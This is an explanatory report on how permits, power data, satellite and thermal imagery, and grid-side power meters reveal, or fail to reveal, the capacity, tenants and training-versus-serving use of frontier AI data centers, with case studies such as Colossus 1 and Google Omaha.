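# What physical observation of data centers cannot reveal about frontier AI development

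## What permits, power data and satellite images show

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, that houses specialized AI chips and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. The largest sites now draw about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly Seattle's average consumption, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Sites this large leave traces that outsiders can examine without asking the operator, such as permit applications, substations, and rows of cooling machines in satellite pictures. Researchers, journalists, neighbors and governments use these traces to estimate how much computing a site could do.

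*Physical observation* means evidence about a data center gathered without the operator's cooperation, from permits, power infrastructure or supply records, and aerial or satellite images. It bears directly on a site's *capacity*, the most computing the site could do given its power, cooling and installed chips. People who want to oversee AI development mostly ask about *use*, meaning what the chips are doing, for whom, and for how much of the time. The dispute is over how much they can infer about use from capacity.

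### Training, inference and the units of computing

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a *model*, a very large set of numbers that determines how the system responds to a request. *Training* is computing that creates or changes a model. The model first learns patterns from enormous amounts of text. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it based on its scores. A *training run* is one continuous effort to train a particular model. *Inference* is running a finished model to produce outputs, and engineers call it *serving* when the outputs go to users.

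Training a model and answering users' questions both consist of arithmetic, measured in *FLOP*. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that training a recent frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes around 10^26 FLOP, and a single chatbot answer around 10^14. Developers also use many times as much computation on experiments, abandoned approaches and models they never release as they do on the final training run.

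A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 8-bit precision, a coarse number format that suits AI training. At that speed, one H100 would take about 1,600 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Developers therefore network tens or hundreds of thousands of chips into a *cluster*, a group that can work on one job. A job's *utilization* is the share of the cluster's peak speed that it achieves, which is always below 100%. Because companies buy different chips, analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*. A chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as two.

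### Permits

Much of the useful paperwork on data centers comes from air quality permits. Backup power usually comes from diesel generators, and because these pollute when they run, the owner normally has to obtain a permit. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates the size of individual sites, treats these permits as one of the best sources on future plans. They list at least the number of generators and the power of each, and applications often also include blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of buildings.

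Virginia, which has one of the densest concentrations of data centers in the United States, publishes a running list of the air permits it issues for them. *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers*, from the state's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), gives a site name, permit type, date and county for each entry. One such permit, Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Permit to Construct and Operate* (2023), authorizes Amazon Data Services to build and run emergency generators at four addresses on Quail Ridge Lane in Aldie. Another, which Virginia DEQ (2023) issued to a company called SI NVA02D, identifies one generator as a 1,000-kilowatt Caterpillar C32.

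Adding up these ratings across a site gives its planned backup power. Owners often size backup power to carry the full load, but Epoch AI warns that at a growing number of the largest sites it falls well short of peak demand. The owner's name on a permit is that of a legal entity and may not identify the company behind the site. One permit holder on the Virginia list, for example, is Nova Mango Farms LLC.

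Permits record what developers plan and are allowed to build, which can be more or less than what is on the site. The developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight data center in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four. Rives (2026) reports in *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision* that in Covington, Georgia, one company was installing gas generators beside a data center without a permit, and another had already installed 36 of its 37 planned diesel units without one. State regulators issued a stop-work order there in July 2026 after residents sent them aerial photographs.

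Rules on what needs a permit also leave gaps in the public record. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* records 69 portable gas turbines on a property in Southaven that supplies the AI company xAI. The state had exempted such turbines from its ordinary permit system as "mobile sources" if they stayed on their portable mounts and left within a year. When Mississippi issued a permit for 41 turbines to power Colossus 2, xAI's newer data center, roughly 20 were already running, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*.

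Public permit documents may also become scarcer. Many data centers qualify for a "minor source" permit, which even large industrial sites can get by accepting caps on their pollution, as a lawyer explains in Marketplace's *Proposed EPA rollbacks could nix public comment requirements for data centers* (2026). Federal rules require states to notify the public before granting these permits. Boston 25 News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has proposed dropping this requirement and letting each state decide, with a final rule likely in 2027. The agency says states can keep their notices, and Ohio already takes comments on all such permits. A separate EPA proposal of May 2026, described in National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026), would let builders put up building shells and pour some foundations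 before they have an air permit.

### Power

The power supply limits how much computing a site can do. The substation, where transformers step grid voltage down to a level the site can use, limits how much power the site can draw from the grid. Gas turbines on the property add capacity, which an analyst can estimate by counting them and multiplying by their rated output. The 41 turbines in the Mississippi permit total 1.2 gigawatts. These estimates can be wrong because a substation next to a data hall may serve another customer, and a power plant that feeds the site may be miles away, outside the satellite image.

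Some utilities publish figures for particular customers. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study by the Federation of American Scientists, cites the Memphis utility's May 2025 announcement that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts at its first Colossus site. A supply figure like this is a better guide to actual operation than the size of a substation, and hourly meter readings would be better still. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

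Megawatt figures for data centers may not be directly comparable, because some count only the *IT power* that feeds the computers and others count *facility power*, which also includes cooling and other overheads. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power.

### Images

Satellite pictures of the ordinary kind, taken in visible and near-infrared light, show the outsides of things. The Federation of American Scientists study catalogs what a trained analyst can pick out at a large site:

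| Feature | Appearance from above | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | The largest building, with a pale, flat or low-sloped roof | Floor space for computers |
| Cooling towers | Square or rectangular clusters with large round fan openings | Heat the site can shed by evaporating water |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes topped with a grid of small fans | Heat the site can shed to the air |
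| Backup generators | Thin rectangles in regular rows beside the hall, without fans | Emergency power |
| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | Main power generated on site |
| Substation | A gray concrete lot with steel frames, transformers and cables | Connection to the grid |

Most of these features are visible in images where each pixel covers half a meter of ground, but counting the small fans on a chiller requires pixels of about 30 centimeters or smaller. The patterns vary by country and company. Substations are often indoors in hot, dry places and in China. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, though it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

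Cooling gets the most attention because it is hard to hide. A rack of current AI chips, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Liquid carries the resulting heat to large machines on the roof or beside the building, which release it into the air.

Satellite imagery works best for tracking construction, which is visible in pictures taken months apart. The Federation of American Scientists study lists the stages in order: site clearing and planning of the data hall, foundations, steel framing, roofing and cladding, the arrival of cooling equipment and substations, and commissioning. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, at ten meters per pixel, are enough to date land clearing and new buildings. Before the roof goes on, sharper images may also show how many rows of racks the builders plan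 to install.

Once the building is complete, its exterior changes much less, but images can still give clues about whether it is operating. In an image of a Meta site in Utah, Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats the colored smears made by moving cooling fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are operating. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from orbit, released one of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, in which warm chillers and transformers distinguish the active parts of the site from the dormant ones. SatVu is describing its own product, but the physics is simple enough to make the claim plausible. The Rockdale site mines bitcoin, and chillers warm up when they remove heat from any kind of computation.

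Sources disagree about how well satellite images identify AI data centers. Epoch AI says the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation distinguishes a modern AI data center from warehouses and factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. The views differ partly because Epoch AI usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or a permit and then looks for the building, which is easier than scanning a country for unknown sites. The Federation of American Scientists study also rates ordinary satellite images as poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch.

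Epoch AI combines this evidence in a public database that it estimates covers about 45 percent of the AI computing deployed worldwide. Its analysts count a site's cooling units, estimate from their type and size how much heat they can remove, and infer the IT power from the heat. They then divide by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips, expressed in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reports that 80 percent of its power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for an estimate of 500 megawatts means a range of about 360 to 700. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model produced an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The factor of 1.4 applies only to power, and a site's computing also depends heavily on the type of chip, which the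 analysts usually infer from what the owner has probably bought. On Epoch AI's current figures, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has more IT power than Colossus 2 (1,037 megawatts against 946) but about a quarter less computing.

### The argument from capacity to use

None of these methods looks inside the building, and the Federation of American Scientists study concludes that images are ill-equipped to show computing activity. The general argument that outside evidence leaves the main questions about AI development open has three premises and a conclusion:

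1. Outside signs track the physical plant: buildings, power supply, cooling.
2. The same plant supports many uses.
3. Most oversight questions concern use.
4. So outside signs alone do not answer most oversight questions.

One data center can support many uses. Epoch AI's definition of an AI data center covers sites where companies experiment on models, train them and deploy them. Overseers want to know who is running the chips, whether the work is training or serving, how capable the resulting model is and what precautions its developer took. They also want to know whether a training run has passed a *compute threshold*, an amount of training FLOP above which a legal or treaty duty applies. An entry in Epoch AI's database shows that a site's user can be less certain than its computing capacity. *Google Omaha* estimates 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents at a site in Nebraska,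 but lists Google DeepMind as the user only with the label "speculative".

Still, the conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand. The argument also requires that different uses of a site produce the same external signs, or nearly the same. A stadium hosts football matches and concerts, and people outside can easily tell which is on. Whether the uses of a data center can be told apart is a factual matter about electricity, heat and how companies schedule their work, and the answer could differ from one question to the next. The premise about the physical plant also needs some care, because spinning fans, warm transformers and especially meter readings reflect what a site is doing at the moment as well as what it contains.

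### When an observation counts as evidence

What the argument lacks is a way of deciding, for a given observation and a given question, whether the one bears on the other. A simple test does the job: an observation reveals a fact only if it would probably look different were the fact otherwise. The measure is the *likelihood ratio*, which states how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another:

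likelihood ratio = P(observation if A is true) ÷ P(observation if B is true)

Updating a belief means multiplying the prior odds by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the observation cannot distinguish between the hypotheses.

How much a satellite image reveals depends on the question, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst sees a long row of chillers at a large building in a county where one such building in ten is an AI data center and the rest are warehouses. If 90 percent of AI data centers and 1 percent of warehouses have such a row, the likelihood ratio is 90. The odds that the building is an AI data center rise from 1:9 to 10:1, a probability of about 91 percent. Now suppose the analyst asks whether the site trains models or serves users, starting from even odds. If 90 percent of both kinds of site have chillers, the ratio is 1 and the odds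 stay even. A sharper image of the chillers would not help, because they are equally common at both kinds of site.

Weak evidence falls between those cases and differs in kind from no evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that another sign appears at 60 percent of training sites and 30 percent of serving sites. The ratio is 2, so even odds become 2 to 1, or about a 67 percent probability that the site is used for training. That is too weak to justify a penalty. But three independent signs of the same strength would bring the odds to 8 to 1, whereas any number of observations with a ratio of 1 would leave them even. Independence is a demanding condition, since three photographs of the same chillers amount to roughly one observation. The test also applies to missing signs. A building without visible cooling is less likely to be an AI data center, but Amazon's standard design makes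 that inference unsafe.

Weak evidence can also help decide where to use stronger methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a proposal for checking compliance with future treaties, predicts that satellite images will help locate hidden data centers, especially when combined with inspections of suspect sites. If inspectors can visit only five of fifty sites, a sign with a ratio of 2 helps them choose which to visit first.

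## Who uses a data center, and how much of it

"Capacity" can refer to several amounts at the same site. A developer may hold a permit for more power capacity than it ever builds. A finished building may be half empty, and the chips in its racks may be off, or on but waiting for data. Outside evidence bears on each amount differently, so it helps to separate five quantities.

| Quantity | Meaning | Outside evidence | Where the evidence stops |
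|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted power | What the authorities allow the owner to build | Air permits and other public filings | The owner may build less, or build later |
| Built power | What the finished electrical and cooling equipment can support | Images of cooling units and substations | Some buildings have no visible cooling, and finished equipment may not be running |
| Chips installed | AI chips in racks at the site | Company disclosures, or estimates from power and chip sales | Nobody outside can see the racks |
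| Chips switched on | Installed chips that have power and are running | Utility figures, heat, moving fans, parked cars | These track whole buildings, whatever the equipment inside |
| Chips doing useful work | The share of peak speed that goes into a job | None; outsiders depend on leaks and company statements | |

### From planned power to working chips

The gap between planned and built data centers is fairly easy to observe because construction is visible from above. Sims reports in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* that the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 American projects due to add at least 16 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Only about 5 gigawatts were under construction. Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the year's planned data centers to be delayed or canceled. Since construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, its figures suggest a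 larger shortfall, unless part of the 16 gigawatts had already opened. The count is only a rough guide to how much permitted power goes unbuilt, because it covers announced plans, and not all of them have permits.

Outsiders usually have to infer when a finished building starts operating. Epoch AI estimated when the first building at Google's Omaha site opened from its roof, which was six months old, and the surrounding equipment, which had looked complete for five months. At Abilene, a Texas site where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, two more buildings looked complete in March 2026. Fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the two already running, so Epoch AI concluded that they might still be ramping up. These are reasonable guesses, but a late chip delivery would make them wrong without changing what the images show.

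Built power is hardest to estimate when the cooling equipment is hidden from view, as in Amazon's standard building. Epoch AI's model for estimating power from cooling fans does not cover such buildings. Epoch AI considers such designs rare among modern AI data centers and expects them to become less practical as racks draw more power.

Even a good estimate of a data center's built power doesn't show which chips are inside. Epoch AI assigns about 79 megawatts of IT power to each of the three finished buildings at Omaha, but estimates their computing capacity at roughly 40,000, 48,000 and 111,000 H100-equivalents. The difference comes from assumptions about which generation of Google's chips went into each building. Satellite images would look the same if Google had filled the third building with the same chips as the first, but the estimate for the third would then be nearly three times too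 high.

Epoch AI bases these assumptions partly on chip sales, and allows about three months between a chip's sale and its first use. Recent reports of chips waiting for electricity make that interval less certain. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) relays a Business Insider report based on internal emails at Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS expected about $5 billion worth of Nvidia server racks in August 2026 and around $3 billion every month after that, but some of its data centers lacked the power to run them, and some racks were waiting in warehouses.

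IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* cautions that this does not show that all the incoming racks are idle, and an Amazon spokesperson defended keeping finished hardware close to where it will go. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", TechRadar reported. Neither company has said how many chips were waiting, so the size of this gap is unknown.

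Figures for average load are better, though still approximate. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined facility capacity of 19.6 gigawatts. If they use 60 to 80 percent of that on average, as Epoch AI estimates, they draw about 12 to 16 gigawatts and leave about 4 to 8 unused. Some of the shortfall may occur before the power reaches the site. Rod Evans, a vice president at Nvidia, claims that a customer who contracts for 100 megawatts gets about 93 "with a bit of luck", according to TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*.

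Evans also claims that at most 70 percent of the electricity an AI data center draws goes into AI work. In his breakdown, cooling, distribution and conversion take 20 percent, and badly configured racks, failures and restarts take another 10. Nvidia is designing data centers meant to reduce these losses, so it has an interest in a high estimate of them. The 20 percent is credible because Epoch AI separately estimates that facility power is about 1.3 times IT power, which implies a loss of 23 percent. The other 10 percent has no comparable support.

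Utilization is the hardest of these unknowns to estimate from outside. A chip still draws power while it waits for data from other chips, so electricity use and heat are poor measures of how much work it does. The best public figures come from leaks. The Information reported that xAI's utilization was around 11 percent on roughly 500,000 Nvidia chips, citing a person who had seen the number in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company told the publication that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to exceed 40 percent.

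At 11 percent of their nominal speed, 500,000 chips do as much useful computing as 137,500 identical chips at 40 percent. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips could therefore misjudge the work done by a factor of 3.6. That is a much larger error than in most of Epoch AI's power estimates, which should be accurate to within a factor of 1.4. The 11 percent figure comes from one unnamed source and covers a few weeks at one company, but it is still a useful indication of how far a very large fleet can fall below its nominal speed.

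### Owners and tenants

Epoch AI acknowledges that even after a perfect analysis of a data center, it may not know who uses the site or what portion they use. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from larger companies, including Oracle and Amazon, and often keep secret which sites a deal covers. TechSpot quoted almost the same warning from Epoch AI soon after the database opened in late 2025 with 13 sites. The warning still applies now that the database covers 96.

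Epoch AI's records show that outsiders know much less about data centers' tenants than about their equipment. Epoch AI estimates power and computing for all 96 sites, but names a chip owner for only 86 and a user for 71. In its more detailed records of particular batches of chips, it names a user for 161 of 248. These counts include names marked as only likely or speculative, so they overstate what Epoch AI knows with confidence. They probably also overstate how often outsiders can identify tenants in general, because Epoch AI finds many of its sites through news reports and company announcements, which often name the tenant.

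The physical evidence for Google Omaha is unusually good. Epoch AI estimated the site's cooling capacity by counting towers and measuring fans, and the result almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. But the site's link to Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, remains speculative. Google has many other uses for AI chips, including renting them to customers. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* mentions an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for 5 gigawatts of capacity, due to start coming online in 2027. A Google building could therefore end up running a competitor's models, and better measurements of its cooling towers would not reveal this.

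A building's exterior can sometimes identify its owner. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched images of the area and recognized the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. Amazon's standard design is strong evidence that Amazon owns a building, because few other companies would build the same thing. It is much weaker evidence of who uses the chips inside, since Amazon builds similar data centers whether it plans to use the chips itself or rent them out.

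### Renting from a distance

A customer can rent a data center's chips over the internet from another country and never visit the site. This matters for US export controls, which restrict sales of the most powerful AI chips to China but do much less to stop Chinese companies from using those chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can remotely access about 1.03 million H100-equivalents of computing, out of a total of 2.8 million. That is more than its estimates for Chinese-made chips, legal imports or smuggling individually.

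The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk's analyst assigned a range of possible sizes to each known or reported project, added a multiplier for undiscovered access, and simulated the possibilities. Projects in Southeast Asia contribute most of the total, and the largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, associated with Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. For some other facilities, including those of China's INF Tech, the analyst had confirmed chip counts. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing China's models need, also came to roughly 2.8 million. That agreement supports the total but doesn't test how much of it comes from remote renting.

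The analyst could sometimes narrow the range using tender documents, press reports and confirmed chip counts. ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud companies what percentage of their computing serves firms based in China, and none would answer. It recommends requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, which the Biden administration floated in January 2024. Such a rule would give the government the names of customers who are hard to identify from satellite images, since a cloud data center looks much the same wherever its customers are based.

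### A change of tenant in Memphis

Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, is a large site whose main user changed. Its owners intended it primarily for xAI's own Grok models, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. In May, Anthropic, a direct competitor, announced that it would use all of the site's computing capacity, which it put at more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while its capacity ramped up, according to SpaceX's stock offering prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026).

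Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* compares overhead images of the site from February and June 15, 2026, and notes no major changes, only some new solar panels beside the building. The large visible changes came earlier, between September 2025 and February 2026, when the operator replaced the air-cooled chillers with cooling towers and connected a third substation. An analyst who took new equipment as the sign of a new tenant would have gotten the date of the tenant's arrival wrong.

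The timing is somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had started using the site by June 1, based on the announcement's promise of access within May. If the handover was still incomplete two weeks later, the June image would partly show the old arrangement. Ordinary images would also not show a change in power consumption. The case applies most directly to a tenant that takes over chips already in place, since deliveries or building work might reveal one that installed its own hardware.

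The deal also revealed that SpaceX had not been using all of its computing capacity. SpaceX presented the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity in our infrastructure", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to use the site for its own models. Data took too long to travel between Colossus 1 and two other campuses more than ten miles away, and the site had an aging network and a mixture of chip generations. Satellite images would not show any of these faults. Epoch AI's estimate for the site stayed at 340 megawatts and 276,000 H100-equivalents from February to June.

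At Colossus 2, it is harder to tell how much each tenant uses. According to the prospectus, SpaceX is training its Grok 5 model there, and Anthropic's agreements cover capacity at both sites. Even an outsider who knew exactly how many chips Colossus 2 has would need information from one of the companies to work out how many each uses. The split could also change quickly, because either party can end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

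### Heat as evidence of activity

Thermal images are the most promising way to observe use without the operator's help. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a warm cooling plant is good evidence that equipment inside is running. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), a sales article for investors from the thermal imaging company SatVu, goes further. It claims that SatVu's images, at 3.5 meters per pixel, can often detect a site going live days or weeks before the owner announces it. It also claims the images can show when only one part of a campus is drawing power.

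Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images and video from drones to determine when data centers are operational, which independently supports the basic method. But drones fly much closer than satellites, so this does not confirm what SatVu can do from orbit. SatVu's own image of Rockdale, Texas, also does not demonstrate the continuous monitoring that the company advertises. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the image came from a satellite whose camera had since failed, and that SatVu had no satellite in orbit when it released the image.

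Even a perfect thermal image would do little to distinguish the bitcoin mine at Rockdale from an AI data center, because the two are about equally likely to be warm. The mine's chips repeat one kind of calculation and cannot train or run a language model, but an analyst would need other sources, such as company filings or news reports, to learn which kind of site it is. Heat also does little to show whether a cluster's owner or a foreign customer is using the chips.

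Heat is most useful for checking an operator's claim about whether a site is running. A claim that a building is idle would be suspect if its cooling plant were warm on several nights, as would a claim that a site is busy if its plant were cold. Repeated thermal images could also help date the opening of each building on a campus, improving on guesses based on roofs and parked cars.

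## Whether a cluster is training models or serving users

Meta has a 150-megawatt data center that houses 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in five buildings. The company can use it "for either training or inference jobs", according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026). Its engineers had to plan the power supply for the most demanding job the site might run, which is *pre-training*, the first stage of training. The site needed the same electrical equipment whichever job it went on to do, so its permits and satellite images provide almost no evidence about whether it is training models or serving users.

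Size is a slightly better clue, though still a weak one. The largest training runs need many chips on a fast shared network, while a company can spread serving across many smaller sites, so a very large campus is somewhat more likely to be for training. But when Anthropic took over Colossus 1, a very large site, it announced the deal together with higher usage limits for its customers, which suggests that at least some of the chips there went to serving.

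Power draw is more promising because it depends on what the chips are doing. If training and serving draw power in different patterns, someone with a good enough meter could tell them apart without entering the building. This is a serious objection to the argument from capacity to use.

### Why the two jobs draw power differently

Large-scale training proceeds in short cycles. In each cycle, every chip runs its share of a small batch of data through the model and calculates how the model's numbers should change to improve the result. The chips then combine their calculations over the network so that every copy of the model receives the same correction. No chip can start the next batch until this exchange is complete, so the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole cluster.

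*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, uses data from real training jobs to describe how training affects the power supply. A chip draws close to its maximum power while it calculates, and its draw can fall close to idle while it exchanges results with other chips. Because all the chips do this together, the site's total power also rises and falls, with each cycle lasting from about one second to tens of seconds. In readings from a large job on racks of H100 chips, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. According to the paper, the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts at scale.

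A rough calculation gives a swing of similar size. An H100 draws up to 700 watts at full load and about 100 watts when idle. Allowing for losses of about a tenth in the power supply, each chip's demand on the grid swings by about 667 watts. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates a swing of 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 chips in step. That is closer to a maximum than a typical value, because it assumes that every chip drops to idle. In Ko and Zhu's model of training power (*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, 2025), power falls by only about 30 percent during the exchange. The same cluster's demand would then swing by about 23 megawatts, which is still a lot for a grid to absorb every second or so.

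When a cluster serves users, its chips don't all raise and lower their power draw together. Requests arrive at irregular times, and the software that runs the model adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step. Separate copies of the model also don't need to synchronize with each other. For illustration, suppose the power draw of each of 100,000 chips varies by 300 watts. The total would swing by 30 megawatts if the chips varied together, but typically by only about 0.1 megawatts (300 watts times the square root of 100,000) if they varied independently, because most of the ups and downs would cancel out.

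*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which operators could safely reclaim only about 3 percent of the power set aside for training, because the servers reached peak power at the same time. They could reclaim about 21 percent of the power set aside for inference, even though individual servers had high peaks.

Over a whole day, activity should instead vary more at a site serving users than at one training models. People use chatbots more when they are awake, so a site that serves one region should be busier in the daytime than at night. A pre-training run doesn't depend on user demand, and its owner has a strong incentive to keep the chips running around the clock.

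### What different power records could show

Whether an outsider could use these differences depends on how often the meter takes a reading.

| Record | What it contains | What it could show about training and serving |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit | A limit on equipment or emissions, often fixed for years | Nothing |
| Annual electricity total | Average load over the year | How heavily the site ran, on either job |
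| Hourly utility record | 24 averages a day | A daily rise and fall, or a steady load |
| Utility scheduling data | One value every 5 to 15 minutes | The same daily pattern in finer detail |
| Fast meter | At least two readings a second | The training cycle itself |

The training cycle is barely visible in an hourly record. Averaging over τ seconds shrinks a ripple of f cycles per second to at most 1/(πfτ) of its original size. For one cycle per second and an hourly average, that is about one part in 11,000, so a 100-megawatt swing would change the hourly figures by less than 9 kilowatts. It would change 15-minute averages by at most about 35 kilowatts. Choukse and colleagues say that utilities usually compare planned and actual consumption at intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, so their routine scheduling data would not show the cycle.

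An hourly record could still show the daily pattern, but other factors can also create or hide one. Cooling takes more power in hot weather. Meta's planners set aside 300 kilowatts of every 3 megawatts for cooling and other mechanical equipment, and Ardestani and colleagues found that summer demand sometimes exceeded their estimates. A training site could therefore use noticeably more power on hot afternoons without any users. A serving site with customers on several continents might have a fairly flat load. An hourly record probably has a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1, but estimating it would require records from many sites with known uses.

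The difference in spare power is even harder to use from outside. An analyst would need an accurate figure for a site's power limit to tell whether the site peaks near it or leaves a fifth of its power unused. Epoch AI's power estimates are too imprecise for that.

A fast meter on the grid side would avoid most of these problems, and grid operators have their own reasons to want one. Power plants and long transmission lines naturally oscillate at certain frequencies, and a load that swings at one of those frequencies can damage equipment. Choukse and colleagues describe a January 2019 incident in which a faulty unit at a Florida power plant caused an oscillation of about 200 megawatts that stopped only after operators took the unit offline. They warn that the synchronized part of a large training job could be much larger than that. They also report that several utilities have documented the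 effects of synchronized computing on their grids.

A utility could in principle record a site's training cycle from its own side of the substation, without the operator's cooperation. This would count as physical observation under the definition used here. The method works less well at a site with its own gas turbines, such as Colossus 2, because the utility does not meter the power those turbines supply to the site.

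### Experiments on telling training from serving

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports the most direct test of a meter at the edge of a site, using simulated power readings for two versions of a data center. A large training run took 90 percent of the computing load in one version, and inference took that share in the other. In both, four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adjust an existing model, made up the remaining 10 percent. The task was to tell the versions apart from five minutes of readings.

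The detector divides the readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency. It then looks for one strong oscillation that persists from piece to piece and whose frequency changes only slowly. Sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use the same technique to follow faint, drifting signals. The detector has to allow for drift because overheated chips and congested networks make the training cycle speed up and slow down. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of training runs with a steady cycle but only 23 percent of those with moderate drift.

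The drift-following detector caught every run at moderate drift and 96 percent at the most extreme drift tested, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each one over no more than half a second.

These figures imply a likelihood ratio of at least 96, far higher than satellite images offer on this question. Starting from even odds, one alarm would raise the probability of training to about 99 percent. If only one site in fifty were running a large training job, the same alarm would raise it to about 66 percent. But a day contains 288 five-minute periods, so at a 1 percent false alarm rate, a site with no large training run would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test that pools the evidence over a whole day, which raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days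 without a large run.

The main uncertainty is how far these results apply to real data centers. The simulated training follows Ko and Zhu's model, which draws on published measurements, but they could not check it against whole facilities because companies keep those readings private. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also mentions a lack of real-world data on the fluctuations. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not compared it with real readings. They deliberately made its fluctuations large by treating all the serving as a single unit. Real serving across thousands of independent servers should fluctuate less, which would make training easier to distinguish.

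Kinds of computing that the simulation did not include could raise false alarms, because the detector picks up any regular cycle in power use. Bulk inference, such as testing a model on thousands of questions, can repeat at regular intervals, and so can the work of servers that only process incoming prompts. Kimpson and colleagues also found an oscillation on a real Nvidia A100 that came from the chip's own power controls. A verifier could list the known oscillations for each site, but would need access to the hardware to do so.

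The detector may also miss some ordinary training. It searches for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but the estimate of a 66.7-megawatt swing assumes that large H100 runs take 1 to 10 seconds per cycle. A verifier could search for slower cycles by using longer pieces of the record, but the published detection rates do not cover those cycles.

Experiments on real chips have distinguished training from inference with high accuracy, but they relied on measurements taken inside the server. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with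 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the chip updated the model's weights, because this step mostly moves data in and out of memory.

The researchers chose settings that ensured every training recording in this experiment contained at least one complete update. Five seconds might be too short to capture one in a large run with a longer cycle, although a longer recording would solve that. Access is a harder limitation because, although the probe belongs to the inspector and does not depend on the operator's software, someone has to install it inside the machine. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that an authority would probably also need to monitor it continuously on site.

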